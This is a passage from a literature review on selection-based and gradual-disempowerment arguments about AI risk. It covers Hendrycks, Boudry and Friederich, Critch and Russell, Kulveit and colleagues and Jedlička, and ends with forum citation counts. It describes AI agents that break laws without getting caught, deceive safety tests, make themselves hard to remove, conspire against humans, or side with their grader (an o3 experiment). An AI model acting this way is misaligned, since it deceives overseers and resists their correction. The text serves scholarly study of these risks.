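The sharpest objection in that discussion was that superintelligent systems would not evolve, because they could protect their goals from copying errors. The objector argued that any sensible system would devote 0.001% of its resources to extra storage if that made copying perfect. Another participant answered that exact copying does not keep a goal stable while the system's reasoning changes. Bostrom's point about uploads, that the unwanted variants may already be in the starting population, also applies here. If several companies release systems with different goals, those systems can compete without any mutation. The objector seems to have seen this, since he expected a "smallish number" of superintelligences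 to expand as "a squabbling mess".

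## Two texts after 2022 and how they treat their predecessors

In March 2023, 17 months after the exchange about copying errors, Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the most explicit selection argument about AI up to that time. He expected variation to come from customers giving each AI agent its own goals and limits, so his argument did not need copying errors. He usually writes for machine learning researchers, but he meant this paper for a wide audience.

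### Selfish AI from two premises

The argument has two premises:

1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise shape which systems survive.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and AI development lacks the special conditions under which it produces altruism.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, and that humanity could lose control of its future to them.

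In Hendrycks's technical sense, an agent behaves selfishly when it spreads its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both. An AI that takes over someone's job also counts, even if it has no concept of a person. The definition is broad enough to include a power loom, which makes the conclusion easier to reach but less alarming. In an appendix, Hendrycks accepts that selfish agents do not always seek power or preserve themselves, and mentions that elephants evolve to be smaller and weaker where they have no predators.

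He therefore needs a separate reason to expect deception and power-seeking, which he finds in the limits companies set. One company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less responsible rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will generally do better, and other companies will copy it. Similarly, an agent that runs a company's daily operations is more likely to last than one the company hardly relies on, because it is harder to drop.

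Hendrycks thinks AI will easily meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. The last column gives a possible weakness in each case.

| Condition | Why Hendrycks expects AI to meet it | Where this could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Armies, firms and private users want different agents, and a mixed group of AIs is more accurate than a single one | Most agents may share one base model and differ little in the traits that matter |
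| Retention | Developers adapt earlier versions, and even when they train from scratch they reuse data, architectures and training environments | A new system can have an old architecture without inheriting a motive |
| Differential fitness | People copy agents that are accurate, efficient or hard to remove | Buyers may prefer agents that obey |

Biologists explain altruism in several ways, and Hendrycks argues that none of them would protect people for long. Animals return favours, but people will have little to offer once AIs are far more capable. Animals also help their relatives, but an AI's nearest relatives are other AIs. Natural selection can favour groups whose members cooperate, but AI-only groups would do better than groups that humans slowed down. AIs might also reason their way to morality, but that would help people only if reason can discover moral truths, acting on those truths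 is good for humans, and AIs choose to act on them. A utilitarian AI, for example, might decide to replace people with digital minds that need less space and energy.

The point about favours is the most open to dispute. The retired humans in Hanson's economy of copied minds, or "ems", also had no useful work to offer, but he expected them to keep their property because the ems would rely on the same laws.

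Hendrycks writes that natural selection is certain under such basic conditions, leaving only its intensity in question. But his appendix also gives a stricter version, following Godfrey-Smith, in which successors must keep the trait "without developmental bias". Developers who correct an unwanted trait in new copies introduce such a bias. In the earlier example, such correction shrank the corner-cutters' share despite their advantage. The three basic conditions therefore do not guarantee that selfishness will spread, and the argument also needs a reason why correction would fail.

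### Why developers might not choose better systems

Hendrycks counts most human choices of AI designs as part of natural selection. Companies choose whatever keeps them competitive, which may differ from what they would ideally want. He writes that, on this view, nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. If one company accepts a less competitive system because it is safer, another company can sell the more selfish one.

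Testing is also an imperfect filter. Volkswagen installed software that made its cars run cleanly during official emissions tests and pollute more on the road. The government had meant to reward clean engines but was rewarding cars that passed the test. Hendrycks also cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's example that human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it. Aggression persists because many aggressive people restrain themselves when they expect punishment, then pass the tendency on to their children. Even an AI that could not lie might pass the tests if it believed that a dangerous plan was safe.

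Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess and other games by playing against itself, without anyone writing down its strategy. Large language models then gained abilities that their developers had not predicted, including some they tried to suppress. This history supports the claim that people will give up understanding for performance. It is weaker evidence that AI systems have become more selfish, because a system can be hard to understand and still do what its owner wants.

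Hendrycks's most unusual remedy is an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AIs and humans that would stop any single AI from exploiting the rest. He compares it to early humans banding together against would-be tyrants. It would work only while no member was stronger than all the others combined, and its AI members might conspire against the humans. If such a coalition could impose its rules on everyone, it would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, although Hendrycks does not use the word. He also advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades, since rights would limit people's power to decide which AIs spread.

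### Domesticated AI

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2023) accepted that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but denied that AI would therefore be selfish. The final version, Boudry and Friederich (2024), appeared in a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety. The issue's editor recommended the paper in a forum post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans*, saying that it showed serious problems with an influential idea.

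Boudry and Friederich's main example is the dog. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or preventing them from breeding. Lewontin's conditions hold, since dogs vary, inherit their temperament, and differ in how many puppies they leave, but the result is the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of a "semantic shift". He uses a definition of natural selection that includes breeding when he argues that it applies to AI, but he predicts selfishness from what happens in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed. Godfrey-Smith's remark that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance in biology supports the broad definition but not the prediction of selfishness.

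They also use Godfrey-Smith's later idea that populations can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit their traits from one or two parents and change in small steps. AI companies borrow from one another and sometimes redesign whole systems, so the lines of descent are mixed, and engineers can partly predict what a change will do. The mixed descent matters less than the engineers' foresight, because if every company can copy a rival's profitable trick, the trick may spread faster than it would by descent alone.

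On this account, an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems were still domesticated when Boudry and Friederich wrote, because people decided which ones to develop and release. They stress that domestication does not make a system safe, since some breeders want vicious dogs and an army may want lethal AI.

Hendrycks wrote before this criticism appeared, but his appendix answers it. Competing breeders cannot simply breed for the traits they would like. Suppose breaking a rule earns a company $1 million and the fine is $5 million. If regulators catch one violation in ten, an agent willing to break the rule gains its owner an average of $500,000 per violation, but if they catch four in ten, it loses its owner an average of $1 million. Companies that choose agents only by profit will breed law-breakers in the first case and law-abiding agents in the second. People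 control reproduction in both cases, so domestication alone doesn't determine the outcome.

Boudry and Friederich reply that markets have often rewarded safety. Airlines compete on their safety records, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 helped to bankrupt Pan Am. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy, although critics had predicted that competition would make it more dangerous. However, both industries had strict regulators, and plane crashes were obvious to passengers. Hendrycks also cites aviation, where American commercial deaths fell 95% over 20 years, but he points out that regulators learned from accidents what rules to write, and he wants rules for AI before accidents happen.

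Boudry and Friederich admit that AI has far more uses than a reactor and that its makers understand it less. They answer that breeders succeeded for centuries without knowing genetics, although a new potato variety sometimes turned out to be poisonous. The potato example also supports Hendrycks's argument, because a poisonous potato makes people ill soon after they eat it, whereas an AI that behaves well until it has enough power gives its makers no such warning.

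They suspected that this kind of deception argument is circular, because an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. They also knew of no good reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, as a Darwinian account would require. Later experiments on o3 by Højmark and colleagues weaken the charge of circularity. OpenAI controlled every stage of training, yet the model increasingly sided with its grader, which nobody had asked for. But those experiments followed one model through one training run, so they do not show selfishness building up from product to product.

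Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AIs "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing power, they would probably become dangerous. The simulated market of arithmetic services resembles this case more than it resembles a real industry, because its rules copied the most profitable agents automatically and no human breeder inspected them. The undesirable traits that emerged in it therefore support the point on which the two sides agree.

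In the longer run, Boudry and Friederich expect blind selection to matter less, because superintelligent AIs would plan their own development. Hendrycks had considered AIs that can edit their own values and predicted "fitness convergence", in which AIs that value anything besides their own spread lose to those that value only that. Foresight would let an AI change faster and more deliberately, but it would end the competition only if one AI controlled the others or they all agreed to stop competing.

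Boudry criticizes the selection argument but thinks other writers have paid it too little attention. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he called its neglect "strange", since Darwinian selection is a proven way of producing selfish creatures. He thought the more familiar argument, that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to preserve itself and seek power, rested on more contested assumptions.

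### The production web, restated

Two texts restated multipolar arguments in June 2023, three months after Hendrycks's paper. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeated his reasoning about selfish AI in a section that it describes as drawing heavily on his paper. Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023) returned to the production web that Critch had described two years earlier.

Critch and Russell sorted the ways AI could harm a whole society by who is responsible. Their six types range from harm that no single group caused to deliberate attacks by states. The production web belongs to the first type, and so does a shorter story about hiring. In that story, employers use an algorithm to predict whether an applicant is likely to be arrested in the next year. People it marks as risky cannot find work, so more of them steal, and the police use the same algorithm to choose whom to investigate.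 The arrests then make its predictions look right. This is a feedback loop but does not involve selection, because nothing in the story reproduces.

They reduced the production web to four steps:

1. AI spreads while it is helping the people who use it.
2. Companies hand control to AI so that they can work faster, and they prefer to trade with other automated companies because those deals go faster too.
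3. People cannot agree on when or how much to slow down.
4. Once the automated companies can supply one another with everything they need, producing and trading no longer give them a reason to protect people, and they eventually cause harm.

The preference for automated trading partners in step 2 makes automation more advantageous as it spreads. A firm with human managers still has plenty of partners when one company in ten is automated, but very few when nine in ten are.

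The new version is also more specific about the companies' goals. Their software has learned to pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status by imitating human business leaders. Critch and Russell explain why people would not switch the companies off by comparing humanity to ants that live on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest other food, and end up protecting the trees. In their best case, people do shut the production web down, but doing so causes decades of economic disruption and possibly famine.

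They complained that most research papers on such large-scale risks had studied a single misaligned system. The criticism also applied to Russell's 2019 book, which used one human with one machine as a model of humanity's relationship with AI. Their short history of the subject runs from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 through Turing to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but leaves out Hanson.

### How institutions could stop needing people

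Nineteen months later, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, asked what keeps economies and governments useful to people in the first place. Their argument consists of six claims:

1. People influence large systems such as the economy and the state, and these systems mostly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees it.
2. People keep the systems that way through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and also because the systems need human labour and thought.
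3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system can spread to others, for example when companies use their wealth to change the law.
6. If the systems drift together, people could permanently lose the power to command resources or influence events, and might even be unable to feed themselves.

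The argument depends mostly on the second claim. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies make coffee because people want it and can pay for it, and most people can pay because companies need their work. If AI did the work, the money would by default go elsewhere, and companies would try to please whoever received it instead.

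Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. If a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on workers and a tenth of them stop working, it loses 8% of its revenue. If AI companies provide most of the revenue and workers only 5%, the same strike costs it 0.5%. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, while an automated army might not. Kulveit and colleagues compare governments in this future to "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and can therefore be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil revenue, so a country's other institutions matter too.

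This account of the state fills a gap in Critch and Krueger's story of economic displacement, which began after autonomous companies had already replaced human institutions. In the newer scenario, governments can survive and keep holding elections while gradually having less reason to care about the results.

Ideas have depended on people as well. An ideology that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful it could become. If AIs can also create and spread ideas, that limit weakens. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, takes on the same personality after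 a few lines of prompting. The harm so far has been small, and companies now usually adjust their products to prevent it, so this is also an example of correction working.

The culture argument meets Lewontin's conditions more clearly than the argument about the economy and the state does, where companies and governments mostly change their own practices under pressure.

| Part of the argument | Hendrycks | Kulveit and colleagues on the economy and states | Kulveit and colleagues on culture |
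|---|---|---|---|
| Population | AI agents | Companies and governments | Ideas, customs and works of art |
| Variation | Different goals and limits | How far each relies on people | Different content |
| What carries over | Code, training methods and imitated behaviour | Mostly left unstated | Whatever people and AIs repeat, including training data |
| Advantage | Usefulness, power and being hard to remove | Lower costs and faster decisions | Being easy for AIs to understand and pass on |
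| Result | AIs that spread at people's expense | Institutions that no longer need people | Ideas that may harm the people who hold them |
| Why correction fails | Competition and deception | Each system pushes the others the same way | Ideas change faster than people can learn to resist them |

Kulveit and colleagues make a selection claim when they write that those who resist the pressure to replace people will eventually lose their place to those who give in to it. But their conclusion does not require any AI to become selfish. Every AI could follow its instructions while the economy and the state gradually stop meeting people's needs. Someone who accepts Boudry and Friederich's case for domesticated AI could therefore still worry about gradual disempowerment, because the owners of obedient machines might stop needing everyone else.

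Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state taxed AI companies and shared out the money, it would fix the economy by making people depend on the state, just when the state had stopped depending on them. They suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and building AI representatives that can argue for people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, since a country that adopts them alone may fall behind. They write that no one has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

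### Would people accept it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička objected that such scenarios treat people as onlookers. He examined *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He argued that in both, technology drives events, almost every feedback loop makes matters worse, and people do little to interpret what is happening to them, organise or fight back.

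Jedlička draws on many historical examples of resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and income depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost theirs. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different laws.

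His own proposal is the "social singularity", a sudden break in society caused by people's expectations of advanced AI before the AI arrives, much as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will. A prediction of disempowerment might have the opposite effect, by alarming enough people to prevent it.

Part of this criticism is unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether governments, markets and culture could restrain one another. They also discuss revolt, though they expect automated police and surveillance to make it harder. Jedlička himself notes that the machine-breakers' direct effects were often short-lived.

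Differences between countries may not help people either. If countries that rely heavily on AI grow faster, selection can favor them over countries that hold back. Resistance would slow the process only if enough powerful countries resisted or the cautious ones lost little by waiting.

Jedlička is more persuasive about timing. Strikes and revolts work best while employers and governments still need people, and a society that anticipates the harm could act during that period. If it waited until the harm was obvious to everyone, it might have little bargaining power left. He concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt, that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and that nobody can predict when a revolt would come.

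### A departure and a list of ancestors

In an appendix, Hendrycks compares his "evolutionary" view with one he calls "Unreliable Training Causes Misalignment". He says its proponents think of advanced AI as a fanatical optimiser, care only about the AI in the leading laboratory's server room, and believe that aligning it with one person would be enough. He adds that earlier work has struggled to give robust reasons why AI would turn against humans, and often relies on flaws in training or random failures.

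This is a recognisable description of the single-system argument, and Hendrycks says he is contrasting his view with "a cluster" of beliefs, which leaves room for others. But most of the view he presents as his own had already been published.

| Hendrycks's evolutionary view | An earlier text with a similar idea |
|---|---|
| Many AI agents matter, not only the one in the leading laboratory | Hanson, *If Uploads Come First* (1994) |
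| Evolutionary forces wear humanity down | Bostrom, *Existential Risks* (2002) |
| Competition removes values that do not help an agent to spread | Bostrom, *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) |
| Aligning one AI with one person is not enough | Critch and Krueger, *ARCHES* (2020) |
| AIs can push people aside without intending to | Critch's production web (2021) |

Hendrycks's 87 references include none of the five, nor Christiano's *What failure looks like*, Alexander's essays or Hanson's *The Age of Em*. He cites two works by Bostrom, *Superintelligence* and a 2003 article on what is lost by delaying technology. He uses the book only as the source of the paperclip-making AI, and objects that an AI with such a senseless obsession would do badly against rivals without one. He does not mention the book's chapter on worlds with many competing AIs.

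These gaps do not prove that he arrived at the argument alone. He thanks none of the earlier authors, but he could have met it in *Superintelligence* or in conversation. His sources for the selection argument are mostly biologists and philosophers of biology, including Lewontin, Price, Godfrey-Smith and Okasha. He took from them a check of each Lewontin condition and a survey of the ways altruism evolves, both of which the earlier AI texts lacked. Two of his web references have access dates of 12 and 13 December 2022, so he was working on the paper within two weeks of ChatGPT's release.

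Kulveit and colleagues treat earlier writers differently. They quote Bostrom's 2002 warning that evolution could erode our core values, and credit his 2014 book with the image of a Disneyland without children. They cite Alexander for automated corporations that need nobody else, Hanson for the economy of copied minds and his later essays on culture, and Christiano for influence-seeking patterns. They say one of the risks Critch and Russell describe "matches ours", and quote most of the four-step summary. They report Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually hand control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result.

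Kulveit and colleagues use some earlier texts in their argument as well as listing them as related work. To explain why companies would prefer AI to human workers, they cite Hanson on how easily software can be copied. They also cite Christiano on why people could not supervise so much AI labour, and Alexander on AI systems that might in effect own themselves. They claim that their main contribution is to connect systems that earlier writers had studied separately.

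Krueger, who wrote *ARCHES* with Critch in 2020, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with five others, and the group thanks Shulman for his comments. Their reference list omits Bostrom's 2004 essay, Hanson's articles from the 1990s and Critch's 2021 post, so they cite the production web only in its 2023 version. Kulveit and colleagues summarise Hendrycks's paper directly after Christiano's, as part of a literature that Hendrycks had not cited.

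## Rival dates for the revival and the evidence for each

Hanson made a selection argument about AI in 1994, so the dispute is about when an existing argument came back into wide use. Hendrycks's paper looks like a new start if judged by its reference list alone, while the list in *Gradual Disempowerment* makes that paper look like a continuation of earlier work. Four dates for the revival are plausible.

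### The case for each date

By the end of July 2014, Bostrom's chapter on multipolar worlds was in print and Alexander had quoted it in his essay on Moloch. Bostrom had first published the argument in 2004 in *Death and Anti-Death*, but his 2014 book brought it to a much larger audience. "Revival" fits this date well because Bostrom was returning to his own argument after ten years.

Attention then seems to have lapsed. LessWrong's page on multipolar scenarios lists nothing for five years after the 2015 reading guide. The gap is partly due to labelling, since the page omits Hanson's *The Age of Em* and Alexander's ascended economy, both from 2016. Hanson also published a revised edition in 2018, with four new sections and 42% more citations. But these were the same few writers as before, and hardly anyone else took up the subject.

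The years 2019 to 2021 have a better claim by that measure. Christiano's failure story, Critch and Krueger's *ARCHES* (2020) and the production web appeared within about two years, and Christiano and Critch debated the production web in public. The production web also reached newcomers through teaching. One reviewer of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* made everyone they mentored in alignment study it, because it showed that a catastrophe does not require one agent to take over the world. The reviewer thought the researcher Eric Drexler had reached the same insight earlier, but in a work so unreadable that no one cared. Another reader replied that the biggest problems do come from agents and that the post distracted from them.

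Not all three texts make a selection argument. *ARCHES* lacks the retention premise, and Critch supplied it only in the comments under his post. These years are therefore a good date for the return of multipolar scenarios but a weaker one for selection arguments.

The obvious date for the revival of selection arguments in the strict sense is 2023. Hendrycks posted his paper on 28 March and revised it three times by mid-July. The paper reached readers outside AI safety almost at once. In April the economics blog Marginal Revolution responded with *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans*, whose author could not see why Hendrycks found his own argument so forceful and asked for a formal model, since biology and economics have many.

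Some evidence also suggests that Hendrycks reached the argument independently of earlier writing on AI risk. In an interview for Analytics India Magazine's *The Darwinian Tale of AI Ruling The World*, he named two inspirations, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* and Boehm's *Moral Origins*. Neither book belongs to the AI risk literature, which is consistent with his reference list. An interview is an incomplete record of what someone has read, but the two sources are independent, so together they are stronger evidence than either alone.

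The case for 2025 is that Kulveit and colleagues' paper gave the subject a name. After it was published, writers could refer to "gradual disempowerment" as a subject with its own literature, and they began to classify older texts under that name. The paper also extended the argument to culture and the state. 2025 is the weakest of the four dates for the return of selection arguments, because the paper's account of the economy and the state mostly describes institutions that change their own practices.

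### A new class or a continuation

Jedlička calls the gradual scenarios "a new class", and all four examples in his introduction date from 2025. He contrasts them with accounts in which AI systems rapidly seize control, and includes Bostrom's 2014 book among those accounts, despite its chapter on multipolar worlds. He is distinguishing scenarios by speed, so his claim does not bear directly on whether selection arguments are new. Slow scenarios were not new in 2025, since Part I of Christiano's story described one six years earlier.

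Boudry and Friederich come closer to calling Hendrycks's contribution new. They contrast it with a common reassurance from the AI researcher Yann LeCun that AI systems never went through natural selection and so had no need to evolve a survival instinct. Hendrycks replies that they are going through it now. Bostrom and Hanson had already described software minds under selection, so this reply could have been made before 2023, but neither had used it to answer this reassurance.

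Other writers treat the later work as a continuation. Collins, in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, puts Christiano's story first under the core thesis heading and calls it "a precursor". *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a forum post, describes the 2025 paper as further grounding for Christiano's prediction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already tried out his own name for the problem. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he called it "Phase 2", the trouble that remains after people solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse in Phase 1. If several people were looking for a name, the idea was probably circulating before the 2025 paper gave it one.

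The sharpest exchange about novelty took place under the forum version of Kulveit and colleagues' paper. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the scenario was plausible if developers could cheaply align each system with its user, and added that Kosoy and Christiano had already made this argument in reply to "a post making a similar claim", meaning Critch's. He thought shareholders and officials who wanted to keep their power would ask their AI advisers whether they were about to lose it, and would act on the answer.

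One of the paper's co-authors granted that aligning each system might be enough, but expected races between competitors to remain hard to avoid. Another could not see why Kosoy's reply was relevant. This co-author argued that companies and states will develop most AI systems and align them with themselves. In this view, those institutions serve people less faithfully than they seem to, so a system could be perfectly aligned with its institution and still help to push people aside. A commenter on Critch's post had made much the same point about firms and their shareholders in 2021, and in 2025 it became central to the argument.

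One commenter thought the paper was wrong to present the process as really different, because bureaucracies and corporations had been taking influence away from people long before AI. Another pointed out that the paper cites Christiano as arguing that sudden disempowerment is unlikely, although his story includes it. A citation therefore shows that later authors knew an earlier text, but not that they read it as its author intended.

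### What the counts can show

Yearly citation counts would be the natural way to look for a break, but no usable series is available for any of the four most important texts. PhilArchive, an archive of philosophy papers, gives a total of 18 citations for Bostrom's 2004 essay, without dates. That is fewer than one a year, too few to reveal a trend even with dates. An economics database lists works that cite *The Age of Em* under Hanson's name, but it leaves out most writing on AI risk. *ARCHES* and Hendrycks's paper have no usable yearly count. Even a perfect count would not help for Hendrycks's paper, because it dates from March 2023 and has no earlier citations to compare with later ones.

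Forum posts are a better source, but a commenter on *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), a post about LessWrong's changing content, complained that most posts there do not cite earlier work. The commenter could not tell whether an author was building on an old idea or reinventing it. Links and labels therefore do not show all of the continuity between texts.

The table compares two forum counts with the growth of the field. The second column comes from *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences. The last column counts posts that link to the production web post. It excludes comments and counts a post only once if it appeared on two forums.

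| Year | AI safety papers at three conferences | Posts on LessWrong's multipolar page | Posts linking to the production web |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 26 | 4 | not yet published |
| 2021 | 31 | 1 | 17 (from 31 March) |
| 2022 | 48 | 4 | 26 |
| 2023 | 101 | 7 | 25 |
| 2024 | 370 | 6 | 10 |
| 2025 | 744 | 4 | 9 |

Links to the production web jumped in spring 2022, not after ChatGPT's release. Of the 26 posts that linked to it that year, two appeared from January to March, 23 from April to November, and one after the release. The 2023 total was slightly lower, even though it includes four posts about the site's annual review of old posts.

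LessWrong as a whole changed at the same time. According to *So, geez*, no main topic made up more than 30% of posts in 2021, but posts about AI rose steeply from April 2022 while other topics stayed level. The post suggests several causes, including two despairing essays by Yudkowsky, the release of Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, and new programmes that recruited alignment researchers. The extra links probably came from this general rise rather than from any special interest in multipolar scenarios. The rise began almost eight months before ChatGPT was released, so comparing only 2021 with 2023 would make ChatGPT look like the cause.

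The fall in links after 2023 is weak evidence that interest declined. Most posts attract fewer links as they age, and anyone citing the idea in 2025 could choose a newer text. For example, the forum version of *Gradual Disempowerment* is not among the linking posts, because the paper drew on the production web through the 2023 restatement.

Posts on the multipolar page nearly doubled, from 9 in the three years to 2022 to 17 in the three years after. Their share of AI writing on the site rose only if the total grew by less than a factor of 1.9 between those periods. No usable yearly total is available, but AI writing on the site began rising steeply in April 2022, so it probably grew by more than that. Conference papers on AI safety grew almost twelvefold, from 105 to 1,215, so the number of multipolar posts per 100 safety papers fell from about 9 to between 1 and 2.

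That correction is too harsh, because the conference count leaves out blog posts and preprints, where nearly all of these arguments appeared, and the forum may have grown much more slowly than the conferences. The multipolar page is also a poor sample because it omits Hendrycks's paper and *Gradual Disempowerment*, the two texts any account of a later revival would start from. The Alignment Forum, a more selective sister site, lists nine posts under the same heading, four from before 2023 and five from after. Relabelling a few posts could easily change counts this small.

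AI safety research was also growing before 2022. *The state of global AI safety research*, by the research tracker ETO, estimates that it grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022, or about 33% a year. That estimate uses a broad definition that includes work on fairness and data poisoning. Under the narrower definition in the conference count, growth was about 75% a year from 2019 to 2022 and about 150% a year from 2022 to 2025, which fits an acceleration in AI safety research as a whole. Multipolar work could have grown quickly just by keeping pace with the field, but the forum counts don't show that it did. The nearest category in the conference count, the safety of systems with many agents, makes up only 45 of 2,328 papers across all years.

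The post titles give a slightly different impression. The only two on the multipolar page that mention evolution or Darwin are by Kristian Rönn, from August and September 2024. This might mean Hendrycks's vocabulary had begun to spread. But among posts that link to the production web, two of the 43 published through the end of 2022 mention evolution or selection in their titles, as do three of the 46 published since. One of the two earlier posts is *Motivations, Natural Selection, and Curriculum Engineering*, from December 2021.

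### What the later texts added

The counts measure attention, which an argument can gain without changing, so the table compares the arguments themselves. In the fourth column, "bad intent" means that some person or AI system has to want power or want to cause harm.

| Case | What varies | What is retained | What decides who spreads | Does the harm need bad intent? | Would aligning each system prevent it? |
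|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 1994 and 2016 | Skills, values and lowest acceptable wage | The whole mind | Earnings compared with the cost of hardware | No | No, wages fall even if every em is loyal |
| Bostrom, 2004 and 2014 | How much agents spend on anything except growth | Copied minds and modules | Speed of growth | No | Only if aligned systems can keep up or a singleton protects them |
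| Christiano, 2019 (Part II) | What policies aim for | Weights and designs | Test scores, then trust and responsibility | Yes, in the AI systems | Yes |
| Critch and Krueger, 2020 (type 2b) | How far companies rely on people | Left unstated | Success against human institutions | No | No, someone must also manage the whole economy |
| Critch, 2021 | Business practices and cultures | Software and imitated cultures | Speed of production and trade | No | Disputed: Critch says no, Christiano yes |
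| Hendrycks, 2023 | Agents' goals and limits | Code, training methods and imitated behaviour | Usefulness, power and being hard to remove | No, although deception may evolve | No, others can build more selfish rivals |
| Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 | Institutions' reliance on people, and the content of ideas | Ideas and training data; for institutions, mostly unstated | Lower costs, faster decisions and ease of copying by AIs | No | Disputed, even though the paper says no |

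Hanson's row has an entry in each of the first three columns, so variation, retention and a reason why some variants spread were all present in 1994. The idea of harm without bad intent is just as old. The claim that well-behaved individual systems are not enough was in print by 2020, and Christiano's story is the only one in which alignment would clearly be enough. His story is also the predecessor that writers on gradual disempowerment mention most readily. They value it for Part I, which involves little selection, so their citations are better evidence of continuity in slow scenarios than in selection arguments.

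The use of evolutionary theory also predates 2023. Bostrom wrote in the abstract of his 2004 essay that the only remedy might be a worldwide policy of "modifying the fitness function of future intelligent life forms". Hendrycks applied the theory more systematically, condition by condition, and drew a stronger conclusion about developers' efforts. The slides for his machine learning safety course state that "some amount of misalignment is inevitable given natural selection", whereas Bostrom had declined in 2004 to say whether the bad outcome was the default.

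The 2025 treatment of culture has fewer precedents. In the business cultures Critch described, people did the copying. Once AI systems can pass ideas to one another, selection arguments about AI can also apply to the ideas themselves.

The paper's account of the state is also new. Bostrom and Critch had both relied on competition between countries, whereas Kulveit and colleagues rely mainly on governments' dependence on their citizens. That premise would hold even under a single world government, where there could be no selection between states.
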